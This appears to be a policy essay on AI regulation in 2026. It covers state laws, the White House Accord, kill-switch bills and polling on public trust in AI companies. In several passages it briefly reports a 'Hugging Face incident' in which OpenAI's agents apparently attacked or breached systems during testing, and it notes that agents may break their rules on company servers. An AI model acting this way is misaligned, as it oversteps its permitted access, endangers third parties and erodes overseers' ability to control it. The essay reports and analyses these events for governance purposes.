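California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning: companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

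SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly's 2025 analysis of the bill. They must also send the state their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This is enforced self-regulation, except that no regulator approves the developer's framework. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, provided it published its reasons.

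New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A developer's past violations can therefore increase its fine, but they do not affect whether it may release its next model. Illinois also has a law modelled on SB 53, but it adds outside audits.

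On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, both dealing with auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register first. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists rules on independence. For instance, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months.

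SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. The state will judge whether these organisations have the expertise to assess risk and are independent of the companies they examine. Developers can still choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did, but the fee can't depend on the result. Under the Act, no developer needs an audit before it deploys a system.

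CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how legislators weakened, over successive drafts, the legal protection that certification would give AI developers. In one early draft, a developer sued for injury or property damage could use its model's certification as a defence. In a later draft, certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The final Act treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. This seems the right outcome while nobody knows how well these audits predict harm, because the early draft would have made the injured person bear the loss from an auditor's mistake.

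### The White House Accord and the FTC

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee these measures.

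In the AI accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories say that each company should develop its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". They also accept that writing the steps into law may later make sense. The Accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny.

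CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its commitments, but the Accord sets no penalty for breaking them.

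The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against a company that makes misleading public statements about safety, even if no law required those statements. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make them vaguer. An official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating leading AI developers.

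### Whether any current rule rewards a good record

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Grounds for trust | Does a good record widen permission for a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Assessment of each model, usually with outside evaluators | No, the relief covers only models that are no more capable |
| SB 53 | In force | A published framework that the developer follows, and incident reports | No |
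| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with the first official deadlines in 2027 | The auditor's competence and independence | No |
| Illinois's law | Enacted | A published framework and outside audits | No |
| RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Published safety information and reports to the state | No, but repeated violations can bring higher fines |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
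| FTC inquiry | Confirmed in September | Honest public claims | No |

None of these rules gives a developer wider permission for having built safe models before. Most couldn't, because they don't require permission at all.

In June, the US government imposed controls on Fable 5 over a reported weakness in one model. This is the closest the United States has come to withdrawing permission from a frontier developer. Anthropic's previous conduct may have helped the company get a hearing, but no published rule gave that conduct any weight.

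### Proposals for stronger powers

A report that Newsom commissioned recommended in November that California set safety standards itself and require continuing outside assessment. Evaluators would need licences and would give the state their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

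The report also suggests that state officials assign evaluators to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report's proposals are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow them through.

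Three bills in Congress would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The summaries of all three describe judgements about models rather than about their developers' records.

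A fourth bill shows how hard it is to define when such a power applies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

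### Arguments for counting a developer's record

Regulators could also encourage responsible conduct by making permission depend on it, as they could with safety work. A developer that reports its incidents and delays a risky model currently gains little under the law, whereas ETOPS allowed airlines with reliable engines to fly longer routes.

Regulators also have few experts, so they could spend more of those experts' time on companies that have concealed problems and less on companies that have been open. This is sensible even if a safety record is weak evidence about a more capable model, because a company's behavior may carry over when its models' failure rates do not. Managers who told the truth about the last incident are somewhat more likely to tell the truth about the next one. Regulators therefore have more reason to count a company's conduct than its months without an accident.

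The lighter treatment could be modest. A developer with a good record might file fewer documents or get a faster answer, but its new model would still have to pass every test. Denmark and the American workplace safety agency went further by exempting members of safety programmes from inspections, which were the regulator's best chance of noticing when a member no longer deserved membership.

### Arguments against it

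Developers also have more reason to protect their records once permission depends on them, and hiding an incident is one way to do that. Suppose a developer would lose *D* by disclosing an incident and *P* if it were caught hiding one, and the probability of being caught is *q*. The developer does better by hiding the incident when *qP* < *D*. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the penalty for concealment must be more than five times the loss from disclosure to deter it. Every extra privilege that a clean record brings increases *D*.

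A regulator can respond by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, as California arguably did with Cruise. It can also reduce the harm that disclosure does to a company. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from using those reports to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. Driverless car incidents are harder to conceal, because a crash on a public street usually has witnesses. An AI agent may break its rules on a company's own servers, where *q* is low.

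Newcomers would be at a disadvantage because they have no record. The FDA tried to address this by giving companies without a history a lower grade of approval, but they would still have faced slower reviews than established rivals. In AI, such a rule might protect the position of three or four companies. It might also be justified if a company training its first very capable model is more dangerous, but regulators would need evidence of that.

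### Regulatory capture

Familiarity can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company for information, hope to work there or come to see problems as its engineers do.

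The House committee found signs of regulatory capture at the FAA, where managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. Capture does more harm when officials have discretion. If officials can grant a faster release because they consider a developer reliable, that developer has a strong incentive to win their favour, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer earned the faster release.

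AI policy draws on a small group of people who move between companies, governments and nonprofits. The Carnegie report on SB 53 discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The same few people may therefore write the rules, apply them and comply with them. There is nothing improper in these moves, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would understand very little of what developers told it.

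Ayres and Braithwaite knew that the cooperative relationships they recommended between regulators and companies left regulators vulnerable to capture. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the same right to take a company to court. Full access would be difficult in AI, where some of the evidence could help an attacker or a competitor. A regulator could still publish its criteria in advance, give reasons whenever it widens a developer's permission, and let an outside body with security clearance review the confidential evidence.

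A regulator could use a developer's record only to restrict permission. Evidence of concealment could be enough to suspend permission, as it was for Cruise, but a good record would never exempt a more capable model from its own tests. This would weaken the incentive that supporters of earned trust want to create, and careful developers would object that they still had to prove themselves with every release. But it would avoid the FAA's mistake with MCAS and leave a captured regulator less room to favor developers.

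## Does public trust follow evidence of safety?

Unlike regulators, most voters and customers can't read confidential safety cases or question the people who wrote them, so they judge AI developers from the news, their own use of chatbots and their general view of technology companies. Safety work can earn public permission only if that judgement becomes more favourable when safety improves.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

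Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

The table compares this with other polls from the same autumn. The AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* for September and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* for October. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* has the British results. The November figures come from Pew Research Center's *Key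 finding* (2026), with a breakdown from *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026).

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| AP-NORC | September, US adults | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
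| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 US adults | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | Not enough 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October, 3,526 US registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | It could 62% |
| YouGov | October, Britain | Opinion of AI companies | Unfavourable 59% |
| Pew | November, US adults | Confidence that technology leaders will act in the public's best interests | A great deal 4%, a fair amount 29% |

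YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that Britons rated AI companies below arms manufacturers and fast food, but far above tobacco and gambling firms.

Most Americans want independent checks on AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Only 16 per cent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules.

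Respondents give up nothing by supporting independent standards, and few people have thought about who should apply them. Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Fifty-six per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

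Poll results also depend a good deal on wording, according to *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October how great the risk of human extinction was, 33 per cent called it high, The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

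In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of respondents said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on 2,051 interviews in the same month, reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because a conditional pause is a milder demand than a permanent end. Campaigners on either side can find a figure that suits them, so changes over time in answers to the same question are more useful than any single figure.

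### Whether the July incident changed minds

Answers to repeated poll questions mostly did not worsen between spring and autumn, which suggests that the Hugging Face incident did not badly damage confidence in AI. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 per cent. The large rise therefore came before any attack by OpenAI's agents.

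Reuters/Ipsos also asked voters before and after July whether AI could get out of control, and roughly the same share thought it could in October 2026 as in August 2025. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but both of those polls came after OpenAI's admission. The rise could also be chance, because NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points for the September poll, and if the August one was similar, the margin for the change is about 4 points.

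Quinnipiac's polls could detect a change, since opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September. People may react more to a building site and a higher electricity bill than to a hacking incident at a company they have never dealt with.

None of these repeated questions was about trust in AI companies, which may have fallen even though fear of the technology held steady. Trust in them was already low in July 2023, when 82 per cent of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov conducted that poll for an institute that favours caution about AI, so the wording may have raised the figure, but distrust was clearly common before the companies had much of a safety record.

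Surveys repeated over longer periods suggest that opinion responds to how much attention AI gets. In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure published in August 2026 was 52 per cent (Euronews, 2026), from a survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew's earlier surveys show that nearly all of this rise happened between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release gave people a reason to think about AI but little information about how carefully its developers worked.

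Trust can also rise. In 2023, 21 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In May 2025, about 31 per cent had some such trust, while 69 per cent of the 3,007 adults Gallup surveyed had little or none. It would be hard to argue that AI became much safer in those two years.

### Why bad news may count for more

*Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, is an influential account of how organisations lose trust. Slovic gave 103 college students a list of 45 invented news events about a large nuclear power station in their community. Some were favourable, such as a year without reported safety problems, and others were unfavourable, such as the discovery that officials had covered up a problem. The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management.

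The students expected bad news to lower their trust much more than good news would raise it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He suggested that bad news is more noticeable because it is usually a definite event, whereas safe operation mostly means that nothing happens. Distrust can then sustain itself, because people who distrust a company avoid it and so miss evidence that might change their minds.

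The only favourable event that had much effect on the students' trust was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. No AI developer has given an embedded evaluator comparable power.

Slovic's participants predicted how they would react to imaginary events, and people are often wrong about their own reactions. Mathew White and Richard Eiser pointed out in 2005 that many of Slovic's bad events were specific, while many of the good ones were general policies. They found that the asymmetry varied with how specific the information was and how dangerous people considered the hazard. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the principle on genetically modified food in Britain in 2004, their respondents tended to interpret news in line with what they already thought of the technology. This could explain why the Hugging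 Face incident hardly changed the polls, since people who already expected AI companies to lose control of their systems learned little from it.

It can be rational to lose much more trust after a cover-up than you gain after a year without one. Suppose half of all power stations are well run, and that each year a cover-up comes to light at 1 per cent of the well-run stations and 20 per cent of the badly run ones. If one comes to light at your local station, your estimate that it is well run should fall from 50 to about 5 per cent. If none does, your estimate should rise to only about 55 per cent, because most badly run stations also get through the year without an exposed cover-up. For the same reason, months without a scandal are weak evidence that an AI developer is well run.

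### Shared values

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in *Social Trust* (1995) that people mostly trust organisations that seem to share their values. Few people can judge whether a reactor or an AI model is safe, but most feel able to judge whether its managers care about the same things they do. Michael Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Claudia Roth (2000) found that people who thought those responsible for a technology shared their values trusted them more, and also thought the technology had greater benefits and smaller risks.

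Earle and Siegrist later distinguished trust, which rests on shared values, from confidence, which rests on past performance. They argued from experiments in 2006 that people interpret an organisation's performance according to what they believe about its values. For example, if a developer reports that its model passed safety tests, someone who believes the developer puts safety first might take the result as proof of good work, while someone who believes it is racing for profit might suspect that it chose easy tests.

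Better tests may do little to win over people who doubt AI companies' motives, and many Americans seem to have such doubts. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9 per cent to protect the public. People more readily accept that the companies are useful. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the statements about AI companies that Americans most agreed with concerned access to information and scientific research.

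The evidence linking shared values to trust comes largely from surveys, so it is unclear which causes the other. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued in 2005 that trust in the regulators of genetically modified food looked more like a result of people's attitude to the food than a cause of it. People who dislike a technology may express that dislike by saying that its makers are untrustworthy and do not share their values. If so, a better safety record or a better-liked chief executive would do little to raise trust until people saw more use for the product.

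### Labels, seals and audits

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) tested whether certification labels raise trust in AI by interviewing 12 people and surveying 302 others. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, and the effect was larger for high-stakes uses, such as medical decisions, than for low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy but did less to ease doubts about whether the system worked well.

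*In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which a certification seal generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system. The seal raised trust only among people who trusted the institution that issued it. If a developer hires a little-known evaluator to reassure the public, people will first need a reason to trust that evaluator. Participants also most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least.

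Neither study directly compared a thorough audit with a superficial one, so neither shows whether people would trust a developer more after an AAL-3 audit than after an AAL-1 audit. Related evidence suggests that many people would not notice the difference. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave users of a nutrition app either a real explanation of its recommendations or one that conveyed no information, and both produced similar levels of trust.

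Online privacy seals show what can happen when customers cannot tell good certificates from bad ones. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The seal was easy to get, so it appealed most to companies that needed to look better than they were. Edelman did not find this problem with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau. A demanding standard can therefore keep out bad companies, but the public may reward companies that meet a weak one just as readily until somebody exposes it.

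There is less experimental evidence on regulation. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Queensland. They reported in 2023 that the belief that existing safeguards were adequate was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. Passing a law might therefore raise trust, but it may also be that people who already trust AI assume the law is adequate.

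### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has a long safety record, which AI lacks, but public opinion has not followed that record closely. By the usual estimates, which include deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear power causes hundreds of times fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity.

In the United States, support for new nuclear reactors fell after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a majority came to oppose them in the early 1980s, according to Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap (1994). Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but few people outside the industry knew this, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 gave the public a much more vivid picture of the harm a reactor could cause.

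Safety does not easily explain later changes in support for nuclear power either. Gallup found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy just before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the same share did a year later. Support then fell to 44 per cent in 2016, although no American plant had a serious accident in those years. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made energy seem less urgent. By 2025 support had recovered to 61 per cent, as people worried about electricity supply and climate change. The benefits of nuclear power seem to have influenced opinion at least as much as its risks.

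In a Swiss study, Vivianne Visschers and Siegrist surveyed the same 463 people about nuclear power before and after the Fukushima accident, so the changes they found were not caused by sampling different people. Acceptance and trust both fell, but only moderately, and people's earlier views still predicted their later ones well.

People who live near a nuclear reactor seem more likely to approve of it. Surveys for the American nuclear industry have repeatedly found that more than 80 per cent of plants' neighbours are in favour. But many neighbours depend on the plant for jobs or local taxes, and people who feared it may have moved away or never moved in. Karen Parkhill and colleagues interviewed people living near British nuclear stations and found that most had come to see the plant as an ordinary part of life, but that news of an accident elsewhere could suddenly make them anxious again.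 Familiarity had made the risk easier to ignore, but it had not given residents better evidence about it.

### Driverless cars and the effect of direct experience

Public opinion of driverless cars fits Slovic's account better. The American Automobile Association found in late 2017 that 63 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in one. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The death was widely publicised, and within weeks the figure had risen to 73 per cent. By early 2025, after seven years of mostly good results, including Waymo's good crash record, it was 61 per cent, about where it had been before the crash.

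Most of those drivers had never been in a driverless car. Riding in one seems to affect trust more than statistics do. Zhigang Xu and colleagues (2018) questioned 300 people in China before and after a ride in an automated car, and their trust in the technology increased. Volunteers may have felt they ought to be impressed, but comparing the same people before and after at least rules out the possibility that riders trusted the technology more only because they were already enthusiasts.

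Encountering driverless cars on the road may also increase people's trust in them. In Pittsburgh, where several companies were testing the cars, Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians and cyclists who had encountered them expected more safety benefits from them than those who had not. The data came from a survey by a cycling group, so the respondents may not be typical.

Similarly, the more Britons use AI, the more likely they are to view AI companies favourably, according to a YouGov poll reported by TechRadar. In the poll, 34 per cent of daily users had an unfavourable opinion of the companies, compared with 52 per cent of weekly users and 76 per cent of people who never used AI.

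This does not show that using AI improves people's opinion of its makers. People who dislike AI companies have a reason to avoid their products, and people whose jobs benefit from AI may both use it more and like it more. American trends are also evidence against a large effect. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that people were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. YouGov, which polled 1,287 American adults in December 2025, concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust. Use might still have improved opinion while news about jobs and data centres worsened it.

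Even if people come to trust AI by using it, that trust may be poorly founded. A passenger learns from a ride how a driverless car usually brakes and turns, but not how often such cars kill someone. A chatbot's user learns still less about the risks that matter most in deciding whether to permit more capable systems, because the model could give the same helpful answers whether or not it could also help somebody build a weapon. Many people seem to judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

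### Whether permission needs consent

If trust follows evidence so loosely, a developer could show that a model was safe enough and still face a public that did not want it. Some people think the public should then have the last word, because a company has no right to impose a risk on other people for its own profit, even if it has judged the odds correctly. Passengers choose to board a twin-engine airliner, but the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged through San Francisco did not choose to take that risk, and nobody could opt out of a pandemic that began with a misused AI model.

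People seem less willing to accept risks imposed on them than risks they choose. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues later asked people directly and found that familiarity, knowledge and a sense of control also mattered. Most people did not choose the risks of frontier AI, are unfamiliar with them, understand them poorly and feel little control over them.

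A literal requirement for everyone's consent would forbid almost everything, including ordinary cars and hospitals' use of dangerous chemicals. In the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's more workable version, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars, and in return can drive, receive deliveries and call an ambulance. To meet this standard, a developer would have to show that the people its models put at risk also share in the benefits and have some say in the rules.

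The opposing argument is that public distrust can be uninformed, and that acting on it can cause deaths. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. The people exposed to that pollution had not chosen the risk either. Blocking an AI system that would have found new medicines could do similar harm, and the victims would be harder to identify than those of an accident.

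That is a strong reason not to let opinion polls decide each release, particularly when over half of the public say they don't know enough to judge who should assess a model. But the polls do not show that the public wants to block beneficial systems regardless of the evidence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 86 per cent supported independent standards. People can reasonably consent to a procedure, such as licensing by a body that answers to elected politicians, and leave individual decisions to it.

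The technology in Germany's case also had decades of accident data, so economists could show how much harm distrust had done. They can't do the same for the most capable AI models, because nobody has yet shown how safe those models are. Until someone does, the public's preference for slower development and outside checks is hard to dismiss as ignorance, since many safety researchers who know the systems well want the same.
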